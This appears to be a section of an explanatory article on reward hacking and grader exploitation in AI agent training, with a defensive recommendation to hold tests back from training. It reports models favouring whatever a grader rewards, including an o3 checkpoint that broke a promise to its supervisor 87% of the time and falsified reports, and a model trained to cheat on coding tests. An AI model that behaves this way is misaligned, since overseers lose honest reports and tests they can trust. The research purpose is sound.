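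A better judge doesn't remove the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge to train a model on medical questions. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

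Choosing between finished agents by score can also mislead. Stoianov and colleagues built one agent whose reward included matching operators' standard answers. A judge of that match preferred this agent to their final agent in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But with real customers, this agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the final agent closed 84.4%.

### Do models learn what the grader wants?

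An agent might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and behave accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders demand honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are reversed. A model that ignores the grader should not favour the grader's side in either case.

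Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
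| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also applies the method to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

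The main result comes from one training run of an older model, mostly on short coding tasks, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is in agents at work. It still gives the plant a reason not to rely on a test the agent can anticipate, because an agent that reads every report when it expects someone to count the files may skip some when it expects no count.

### Keeping some tests out of training

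*validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce a model that behaves as intended, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer uses the test only to accept or discard finished models, 9% of all models are good and pass, and 9% are bad and pass, so half of the accepted models are good. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and bad models can easily learn to, almost all models pass and the share of good ones probably stays near 10%.

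The drawback of holding back the test is that the developer discards most of its models. Only 18% pass in this example, so it has to train five or six for each one it accepts. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that training on a test can sometimes produce more good models. If doing so raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than if it had held the test back, even if every model then passed. The reply also points out that training methods from the same community tend to fail together, so repeated attempts may help less than the arithmetic implies.

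For deliverables, it makes sense to train on checks that are hard to pass without doing some of the work, such as the file count, and to keep planted defects, a stronger judge and the engineers' own reading out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A fixed bias in either judge can't make one score rise while the other falls, so a widening gap is a warning that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. *RubricArmor* describes rubric dropout as leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

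Held-back tests can also be slow. Chen and colleagues kept the original version of their fact-checker, which took about two minutes per answer, for the final evaluation. The version they used in training took less than five seconds. A plant that buys its agent can hold back a test too, without training anything. It can choose between agents using the file count and the rubric, then test the chosen agent on incident reports with planted defects that the plant has never used before.
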